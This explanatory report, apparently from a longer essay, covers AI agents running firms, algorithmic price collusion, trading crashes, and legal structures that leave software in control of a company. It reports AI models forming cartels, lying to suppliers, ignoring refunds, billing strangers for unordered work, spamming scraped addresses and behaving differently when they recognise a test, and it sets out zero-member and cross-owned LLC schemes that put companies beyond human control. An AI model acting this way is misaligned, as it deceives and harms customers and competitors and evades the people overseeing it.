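The samples are small. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally prone to form cartels, a gap as large as nine runs against four would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, so it had more chances to collude. But after allowing for this, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 sent coordinating emails at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

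Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Andon reports, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. In another, it quoted a new supplier a discount that its own supplier had refused to give, and the new supplier matched it.

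The models often identified their own conduct as wrong. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but still proposed price floors and a division of products between rivals. In one run, Opus 5 ignored refund emails, reasoning that this saved money and computing costs and carried no clear penalty. In terms of the refund example, it treated the chance of a penalty as about zero.

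Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon tentatively suggests that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what is harmful. Opus 4.8 also seemed to refuse collusion to avoid punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. If these interpretations are right, good behaviour in a closely watched test is a poor guide to what these models would do in a firm that nobody is watching. But a few excerpts of a model's reasoning are weak evidence of its motives.

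Misconduct didn't reliably raise profits. Over the same six games, GPT-5.6 Sol gave customers $655 in refunds while Opus 5 gave $8.54, and Sol still won. GPT-6 Astra, which led the solo test, never lied, according to Andon. But Opus 5.5 colluded less than Opus 5 and earned less. Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors and also made less money, but there are simpler explanations for that: it wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, bargained badly and often left its machine mostly empty.

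### Does the prompt explain the result?

A person told to "do whatever it takes" before a board game would feel free to bluff. An agent given the same instruction may also take it as permission, and if it believes it is in a simulation, it may think that no one can get hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. The Arena also allows agents to message competitors, and complaints to management bring only an automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon".

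Clearer instructions seem to help. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI agents that manage other AI agents, in which an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Papirus reports that Anthropic advised more care with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when prompting it to pursue one narrow objective. An owner would be careless not to add a few sentences banning lies, cartels and the refusal of valid refunds.

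But the prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because models given the same kind of task acted so differently. GPT-6 Astra was honest, while GPT-6 Sol, from the same company, was not. Opus 5 colluded in every game and Opus 5.5 in none, which suggests that a developer can train much of this behaviour away, or bring it back, between releases. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, was also told to make a profit, but it gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. Andon points to a shift in training since then, from producing helpful assistants towards rewarding models for achieving goals, which probably explains some of the ruthlessness of Claudius's successors.

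Agents have also engaged in misconduct outside simulations and without a phrase like "whatever it takes" in the prompt. The Bottleneck Labs trial used real money and real people, and its prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." One agent, Qwen 3.8, offered to audit strangers' software projects. When email services blocked it for sending too many messages, it used Stripe, which emails invoices directly to customers, to bill 50 strangers a total of $12,350 for audits they had not ordered. It briefly considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". Another agent, Grok 4.5, took 373 email addresses from a forum thread for job seekers and sent them advertisements for a résumé service. One recipient complained of getting about three a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices.

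These offences were cruder than a cartel, but they had real victims, which makes it less plausible that agents misbehave only because they think they are playing a game. Simulations may be getting less informative anyway, because good behaviour from a model that knows it is being tested is weak evidence of how it would otherwise behave. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the paper describing it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, placed only small orders, and finished 12th.

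### Why a cartel needs punishment

Cartels are unstable because each member gains by cheating. In a July 2026 game described in a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that no one sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. This made it the cheapest seller in a simulation where customers almost always buy the cheapest drink. Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across its runs, Sol broke two, and the third model, Kimi K3, broke one.

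Punishment can hold a cartel together. Suppose two machines sell the same drink, which costs them $1.50, to a total of 100 customers a day. Customers will pay up to $2.50 and buy from whichever machine is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. At $2.50, each machine makes $50 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.49, it gets all the customers and makes $99 that day. But if the other then drops its price to $1.50 and keeps it there, neither makes any profit afterwards. The machine that cut its price first has gained $49 once and loses $50 on every later day.

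Whether cheating pays depends on how much a seller values future profit. If a dollar earned tomorrow is worth *d* dollars today, keeping to the high price is worth 50 + 50*d* + 50*d*² + ... = 50 / (1 − *d*), while cheating is worth 99. The high price is therefore stable if *d* is above about 0.495. With five machines, each would earn only $20 a day by keeping to the high price, and *d* would have to be above about 0.80. This is why economists expect collusion to be harder with more sellers.

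If both machines' owners know that a price cut will start a price war, they may keep prices high without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the worry is that pricing software could learn to do the same.

### How pricing programs learn to collude

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level, with or without an explicit agreement. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the idea emerged around 2015 and became a major topic after a 2020 study by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each possible price and revises the estimates with experience. It works roughly like this:

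1. Two programs each choose a price. Each then sees both prices and its own profit.
2. Each program updates its estimate of how good that price was, given the prices in the previous round.
3. In the next round, it usually picks the price with the best estimate, but sometimes it tries a random one.
4. If a price cut brings more profit now but tends to lead to lower prices from the rival, the program gradually learns that cuts do not pay. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds, high prices can become stable.

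Nobody tells the programs to cooperate, and they do not communicate. Economists measure the result with a profit-gain index:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the firms earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly would. For example, a firm that would earn $20 a day under competition and $60 in a perfect cartel, and actually earns $52, scores (52 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.8. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

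A high score doesn't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to find a better price. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price. Its rival cut its price too, and over the next several rounds both prices rose to about where they had been. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and then return to cooperating, which is much stronger evidence of collusion than high prices alone.

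There is also evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports their finding that in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. If the software were merely better at predicting demand, a single adopter should have gained too. This is the pattern one would expect from collusion, although it does not show what the programs had learned.

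The same review also cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that one seller's ability to change its prices faster than the others is enough to raise prices for everyone. A slower seller has little reason to cut its prices because it knows its faster rival will match any cut at once.

### Language models

Q-learning programs need so many rounds to learn that they are unlikely to be used to run a new shop. Language models start with knowledge of price wars. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put them in a similar pricing game, giving each agent a written record of past prices and profits and its own notes. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that the three claim to be the first to test whether language models would collude on their own in this way.

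The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, even though no one had told them to collude. Small differences in the prompt's wording affected those prices. Agents whose prompt emphasized long-run profit set higher prices and wrote more about avoiding price wars than agents whose prompt also reminded them that lower prices usually bring more sales. An owner could therefore unknowingly raise prices across a market with an innocent-looking sentence in a prompt.

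Later work has found other forms of collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model firms that sold several goods divided the markets without communicating directly, each specializing in some of the goods. It also cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. This second form would be hard to spot from prices alone, because the harm lies partly in what the agents buy.

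### Does collusion depend on the laboratory?

Many economists doubt that these results would hold in ordinary markets, partly because some apparent collusion may come from programs making the same mistakes in learning. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that Q-learning programs collude because they don't explore enough. The programs stop experimenting before learning that low prices would be profitable, and forcing them to explore more pushes prices back towards the competitive level. Dou and colleagues found something similar in simulated financial trading, where a few unlucky results taught programs to avoid aggressive trades permanently.

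Whether pricing software is colluding or making a shared mistake matters less to customers, who pay too much either way, than to regulators, who might fix a shared mistake by changing how the software learns. The distinction also applies less well to language models. Fable 5 proposed a cartel and called it collusion, so its high prices were not the result of too little exploration.

Another objection is that experiments usually match two identical programs, whereas real competitors differ. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that most studies cover markets with only two sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models sellers that differ in patience (the value *d* in the vending example). A less patient seller has more to gain from cheating, so high prices are harder to sustain. The study tests its predictions on agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model.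 Hadfield and Koh point out that AI shopping agents can also intensify competition by making offers easier to compare.

These are good reasons to expect less collusion than the early experiments suggest, especially in markets with many different sellers. The reasons are weaker where a few firms dominate a local market, or where competitors run copies of the same model with similar instructions. The Arena cartels also show that agents able to send email don't have to rely on slow mutual learning to collude. Opus 4.8 warned a rival that the rival would lose a price war, the textbook punishment, against better-funded partners.

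### What competition law can reach

Under American law, it matters how firms keep prices high. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts do not infer an agreement from high prices merely because competitors watch and match each other. A cartel arranged by email, like those in the Arena, would be a fairly ordinary price-fixing case with unusually good evidence, once someone had settled who is legally responsible for the agents. Prosecution is much harder when two programs learn to keep prices high without communicating, because there may be no agreement.

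Recent cases have mostly concerned a different arrangement, in which competitors take advice from the same software. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The government had accused the company of using confidential data from competing landlords to push rents up. The settlement would bar RealPage from using competing landlords' non-public data to recommend current rents, and any such data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old.

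In August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade by licensing the same pricing software. The plaintiffs did not allege that the software shared the hotels' confidential information, and the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations. An AI-operated firm might have no person who could ignore the software's recommendations, so that part of the court's reasoning may not apply to such a firm.

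A California law that took effect on January 1, 2026 goes further. It covers any pricing method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, and it forbids using such a method as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt its prices. The definition might well cover two shops that run on the same language model and feed it each other's public prices. But without coercion, a prosecutor would still have to prove a conspiracy, and there is none if two agents each conclude separately that a price war is a bad idea.

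## What trading algorithms show about speed and chain reactions

Financial markets have the longest record of software making binding economic decisions faster than people can review them. A trading program can make more than a thousand trades a second, and its firm has to honor them even if nobody there wanted them. Some of the worst failures began with one firm's faulty software or a typing error. Others arose when many programs that worked as designed reacted to one another, much as pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. A limit inside each AI-operated firm can stop a faulty program but may do nothing about a chain reaction among many programs.

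### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital Americas, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because a technician missed one computer when installing new software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

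In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors that was due to start on August 1. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. The technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The flag now switched on the new function on those seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

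From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending small orders and did not stop, because it had no working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

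Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened. The position was in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

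Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Together, these positions totaled $6.65 billion and grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic stop set at $2 million in positions would have acted within the first second.

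People were far slower: they had 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market, and then took about another 45 minutes to stop the orders. If they had disconnected the router after five minutes, without knowing what was wrong, the loss at the average rate would have been about $51 million. Most of the damage therefore came from looking for the cause before switching the system off.

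Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the August failure (SEC, 2013), about as much as it had lost every 70 seconds during that failure.

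### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

In the flash crash, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, though no single program malfunctioned so obviously. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fullest official account is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length and supplements it with records of every E-mini trade.

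Investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the sales target for the next minute would rise from about 900 to about 4,500. Heavy trading often means that there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean that traders are rushing to sell. An earlier sale of 75,000 contracts by the same company had taken more than five hours, partly because people handled some of it and the programs used were also set to take account of price and time.

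High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade constantly but rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts. These accounts and slower traders of the same kind never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined, while the seller had sold about 35,000 by 2:45. Other traders bought E-minis and sold shares in the same companies to profit from the price difference, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

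The high-frequency traders then began to sell what they had bought, largely to one another. According to the joint report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49 percent of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. These trades also added to the volume figure that the original seller's program used to set its pace.

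By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard checks whether waiting orders would push the price beyond a set range, which was 6 index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders but cannot trade, and the market reopens with an auction. According to CME Group, the exchange's owner, the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

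Many individual shares kept falling. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, report that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. These prices came from stub quotes, placeholder offers so far from the market price that nobody expects them to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier levels. Exchanges later canceled those trades, and most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

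### What caused the crash?

The joint report attributes the crash to the combination of a nervous market and a large sale made without regard to price. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". The exchange, CME Group (2010), defended the sale, calling the orders legitimate and noting that the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The seller did more than half of its selling while prices were rising again.

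The 5 percent figure understates the pressure from a seller that never buys back. Much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts among themselves, which absorbed almost none of the sale. But the lack of buyers mattered as much as the sale. The exchange is right that the sale alone cannot explain the crash, since prices rose while the program was still selling.

In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a form of manipulation called spoofing. It alleged that his program put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini for over two hours before the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and he admitted the CFTC's allegations in a proposed settlement that the agency announced in 2016.

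Aldrich and colleagues nevertheless think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They rebuilt the list of waiting orders millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. His plea establishes what he did, but it is weak evidence that the crash would not have happened without him.

Others emphasize the connections between markets. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the finance professor Bart Zhou Yueshen describes his research with Albert Menkveld, which found that prices for the same shares drifted apart on different exchanges just before the crash. The shares whose prices drifted first also crashed first. Yueshen and Menkveld estimate that the original seller, a likely cause of the crash, lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling into a broken market.

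Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between prices and high-frequency traders' buying and selling stayed about the same as prices fell. The traders' programs seem to have followed their usual rules in a market where those rules no longer helped. The most likely explanation is still the regulators', that a large, badly designed sale overwhelmed traders who were willing to hold only a small part of it.

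### A mistyped order in London

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares on May 2, 2022, but typed the figure into the field for the number of units. The system created an order for $444 billion.

A pop-up displayed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed. Hard blocks, which the trader could not override, stopped $248 billion of orders. The remaining $196 billion went to a program that blocked a few more orders and scheduled the rest across the day. Its automatic controls then suspended orders worth another $163 billion. After 14 minutes, the trader canceled what was left. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount.

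A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, about $3.4 million a minute. The firm was checking newswires to find out why prices were falling while its own order was still running. One of its monitoring teams emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader canceled the order, and nobody replied.

Knight and Citigroup both made errors that a person could have recognized from the firm's own records. Knight was trading far more than its customers had asked for, and Citigroup's order was thousands of times too large. Limits inside a firm can catch such errors. In the flash crash, each high-frequency trader kept its holdings small, which is prudent for a single firm, but together they could not absorb a large sale. Tighter limits on each firm could have made the crash worse, because the traders would have started selling sooner. The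 two kinds of failure can also combine, since Citigroup's sales were probably too small to cause a 4 percent fall unless other traders reacted to them.

### Would AI agents react alike?

A chain reaction is more likely if traders make the same mistake at the same time. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied whether language models do. They split each model's trades into a part that corrects a wrong price and a remainder. If *N* traders have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average remainder is

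(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

If σ² is the variance of one trader's error and ρ is the correlation between traders' errors, the variance of the average error across *N* traders is (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ². Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In a test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, a single model's variance was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010. Even an unlimited number of such traders would remove only about half of the variance. If their errors were independent, a thousand traders would cut it to about 0.00002.

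More capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so this result is less certain than it appears from the statistics.

The researchers then simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The more of the random traders they replaced with language models, the more closely the price followed the true value. In another version, every model read eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When language models made up the whole market in this version, they often pushed the price away from the true value, and pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline.

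Real news is rarely so unanimous, and the comments included instructions to trade on the lower value, so this was close to a worst case. The market simulation compared only three models, too few to show that better models cause worse crashes. But it does show that traders who steady a market when their information is good can destabilize it when they share the same bad information.

Other evidence is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than human subjects. It also describes a simulated trading program that used a language model to post on social media and learned to mislead another trader, raising its profit by about 50 percent. But the survey found no study of coordination between AI agents at different firms in a live market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another review, warns that agents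 with similar training may crowd into the same trades and then all sell at once, but also notes the lack of large-scale evidence. A flash crash caused by AI agents is therefore plausible, but researchers have seen one only in simulations.

### Limits, off switches and pauses

Regulators have responded with three main safeguards, one of which is the pre-trade limit. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market and block any that exceed preset financial limits or are clearly wrong. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

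The rule already applied to Knight when it failed. Its chief executive had signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the firm never considered in its reviews what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An annual certification evidently protects a firm less well than a limit connected to its software.

Citigroup's accident gives better evidence on which limits work, because the same order was subject to several kinds. Automatic controls stopped or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94 percent. The 711 warnings had no effect, because the trader was free to override them. The hard blocks also had gaps. The limit for a single order was $2 billion, and the London desk had no limit on a whole basket of shares, although Citigroup had given its equivalent desk in New York one in 2013.

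As another safeguard, European Union rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Firms also need someone with the authority to do this before the cause of a problem is clear. The SEC criticized Knight for having no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Pre-trade limits and off switches work inside one firm, while circuit breakers, the main defense against chain reactions, pause trading for everyone. After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a typical version of these bands in a simulation of AI traders. The price cannot move more than 5 percent from its average over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The simulation has a separate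 freeze that acts without waiting for a language model's answer. This seems sensible, because a slow or misled model should not be able to delay its own off switch.

The best-known evidence for pauses is the E-mini's recovery after a five-second halt in trading. CME Group credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because they found that reported prices for a fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen up to 90 seconds behind. Shortly after the pause, late reports began to be labeled as delayed, and prices started to recover almost immediately afterward. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Because this was a single event and the two possible causes came seconds apart, nobody can say how much the pause contributed.

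Pauses can also cause trouble. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Some funds became harder to value because traders could not see current prices for the shares those funds held. A pause is most useful when there are buyers who need time to act, and less useful when it leaves them without information they need.

### How far the comparison holds

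Markets recover quickly from such failures partly because exchanges have powers and records that most of the economy lacks.

| Feature of an exchange | What it makes possible | Closest equivalent in ordinary commerce |
|---|---|---|
| A central operator that sees every order | Pausing all trading in a contract within moments | None for the whole economy; banks and online platforms can freeze accounts they manage |
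| Standard contracts | Comparing each price with the last one and blocking extreme prices | Partial, for commodities and branded goods; poor for services and custom work |
| Power to cancel trades | Undoing thousands of clearly mistaken trades together | Refunds, card disputes and lawsuits, usually one at a time |
| Brokers with a legal duty to set limits | Blocking a bad order before it reaches anyone else | Card limits and credit checks, which mainly protect the bank or lender |

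Even finance has these features only in part. US shares trade on about a dozen exchanges, and pausing trading in the E-mini did not stop Accenture's shares from falling to one cent. But if AI-operated suppliers, shops and lenders began canceling one another's orders in a chain reaction, no operator could pause it. A regulator might not be able to tell that a crash was happening, because there would be no single price to watch.

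Ordinary commerce is safer in other ways, mostly because it is slow. Goods take days to arrive, suppliers check credit and businesses often pay invoices after 30 days, so someone usually has time to notice a mistake. When Mona, the Stockholm café's AI agent, ordered useless eggs, the baristas noticed and the error cost very little. Small budgets also limit losses. Each business in Andon's December trial had $1,000, so a software fault could not have caused losses on the scale of Knight's $10 million a minute.

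In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that priced a textbook about flies based on each other's price. One charged about 0.998 times its rival's price and the other about 1.27 times, so the price rose by roughly 27 percent each round. The biologist Michael Eisen watched it pass $23 million. This was a chain reaction between two working programs, as in the flash crash, but it did little harm because nobody had to buy the book.

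These protections weaken when software also does the buying, and when firms sell things they can deliver instantly, such as advertising, data or computing time. Slowness can also let mistakes last longer. The E-mini recovered in minutes because buyers could see that it was cheap. If dozens of AI-operated firms misread the same forecast and cut their orders, a supplier might lay off its staff or close before anyone found the error, and this could not be reversed the same evening, as exchange trades can be.

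## How software can come to control a legal company

Software has no legal rights of its own, but it could use those of a company it controls. Under American law, a founder may already be able to create a company that must follow a program's decisions, then leave it with no human owner or manager. No court appears to have ruled on such a company. A founder could get much the same result more conventionally by hiring a human director who signs whatever the software produces.

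### Why a company counts as a person

Suppose twenty people pool their money to build a canal. If only human beings could own property, they would have to hold the land jointly, put all their names on every contract, and work out who owned a member's share each time one died. Making the canal company itself a legal person is much simpler, because the company can then hold the land and carry on when its members change.

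Legal personhood of this kind is a set of abilities and does not depend on having a mind. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki includes trusts and government agencies among the bodies that have these abilities, but not ships, animals or trees. A trust can own a house and a dog cannot, even though only the dog has a mind. The law treats algorithms, like dogs, as property, so an algorithm cannot own a house either.

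The leading British case is *Salomon v Salomon* (1897). Aron Salomon, a London boot maker, sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 shares and six relatives held one each. The company soon failed, and its liquidator, who was collecting money for the creditors, argued that Salomon should cover its debts. The House of Lords ruled that the company was a separate person and that its debts were not his. Bayern, Burri and colleagues point out in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that many people had doubted whether the law allowed what was in effect a one-person company. The judges settled the matter without examining the philosophical question of what a person is.

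American companies also have some constitutional rights. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the Supreme Court's justices accepted that the guarantee of equal protection of the laws covers corporations. They announced this before hearing the arguments and gave no reasons. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the court held that corporations have a right to spend money to influence elections. The justices expected voters to be able to see who was spending, but LoPucki notes that donors have since hidden behind layers of companies.

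It is unclear whether a company controlled only by software would have the same constitutional rights as other companies. Bayern and colleagues describe three positions a court could take. It could grant the company all of those rights because it is a legal person, or none of them, reasoning that companies have rights only because people act through them. It could also protect the company's property but not its political speech. *Citizens United* offers some support to both sides on speech, since the Supreme Court relied partly on corporations being associations of citizens and partly on the public's interest in hearing speech whatever its source.

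### The zero-member LLC

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way for software to use a company's legal abilities without new legislation. His method relies on the operating agreement, the private contract in which an LLC's members set its rules. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out four steps. Suppose a founder has written a program that rents online storage in bulk and resells it to the public.

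1. The founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC will act as the program determines.
3. The founder transfers the computers and the rights to the program to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The program is still not a legal person, but when it accepts an order, the LLC has made a contract, and when a customer pays, the LLC owns the money. Many ordinary companies also let software accept orders, but nobody inside this company has the legal power to overrule the program.

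The program need not be intelligent, and a simple set of rules might be enough to run a storage business. The company would need some way to respond to lawsuits, because a defendant who fails to answer can lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance with authority only to defend the company. Because a person starts the company and leaves later, the plan doesn't depend on an AI agent being able to start an LLC under existing rules, which Delaware's secretary of state has doubted.

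### Two companies that own each other

Critics mostly object to the last step, because many LLC laws call for a company without members to dissolve. Bayern's other route, cross-ownership, avoids the problem:

1. The founder registers two LLCs, A and B, and is the only member of each.
2. The founder gives both an operating agreement that leaves decisions to the program.
3. A admits B as a member, and B admits A.
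4. The founder withdraws from both.

Each company now has one member, as the law requires, but the structure includes no humans. Delaware's corporation law limits this kind of circular control by barring a subsidiary from voting the shares it holds in its parent. According to Bayern, the typical LLC law has no such ban. LoPucki doubts that an LLC can exist without members, but he accepts that cross-ownership would work. His agreement is significant because he considers such companies a danger to humanity and does not want to make them seem easy to create.

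Bayern also describes a version in which human owners exist but can do nothing. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members and writes an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder then pays 20 of them to vote against everything, so no proposal can get more than 980 votes. In a simpler version, four supporters of the project could stay on as members and agree that only a unanimous vote can interfere with the program.

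### Would courts accept it?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several critiques of Bayern's proposal, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue without members. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and part of Scherer's argument, as Bayern reports it, is that a company with no members is therefore no longer an LLC.

Bayern replies that the same statute has a section on LLCs that have lost all their members, which sets conditions for them to continue. New York lets an LLC go 180 days without a member, or another period set in its operating agreement. A uniform law many states have used as a model allows 90 days, which Bayern also reads as a default that the agreement can change. Virginia expressly provides for LLCs that begin without members and sets no default time limit.

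Bayern has the stronger argument on the text alone. But lawmakers wrote these provisions for other purposes, such as letting lawyers register companies in advance and keep them "on the shelf" until a buyer appears. Bayern admits that a shelf company differs from a business run indefinitely by software. A judge who considers a law's purpose could reasonably side with Scherer.

In 1915 Max Hachenburg claimed that a limited company could exist permanently without members, and German scholars have debated the question since. The prevailing German view is that it can do so only for a transitional period before it dissolves. Bayern and colleagues observe that one of the main objections to such companies is that nobody is left to make decisions, and that a capable program could make them.

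Scherer also expects courts to reject the scheme as absurd. Bayern answers with the example of a robot's LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot controls the company, and they sue. It is hard to see how the neighbors were wronged, and if the court dissolved the company, it would have to decide who should get the house and the $40,000 gain. A busy online service might have made millions of transactions before anyone sued.

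This is a good argument against undoing past deals, but a court could let those deals stand and still order the company to close. Bayern replies that dissolution only begins a winding-up period, which can last for years, and that the program itself might manage it. Bayern and colleagues are more cautious and acknowledge that this would turn rules meant to be temporary into a permanent arrangement.

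No court appears to have tested either the zero-member LLC or cross-ownership. Bayern cited no such case in 2019, and in 2017 Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over comparable British arrangements. Operating agreements are usually private, so such a company could operate for some time before anyone challenged it. Only one state's courts would have to approve, because American states normally leave a company's internal rules to the state that registered it. Cross-ownership probably has a better chance of being upheld than the zero-member LLC, but a judge's view of either might depend heavily on whether the company was a useful business or a fraud.

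### Crime and escape

LoPucki argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime. The police cannot arrest software, and the threat of prison does not deter it. It has no sympathy for its victims unless someone has designed it to. It can also expand by copying itself, whereas a human criminal has to recruit and trust other people.

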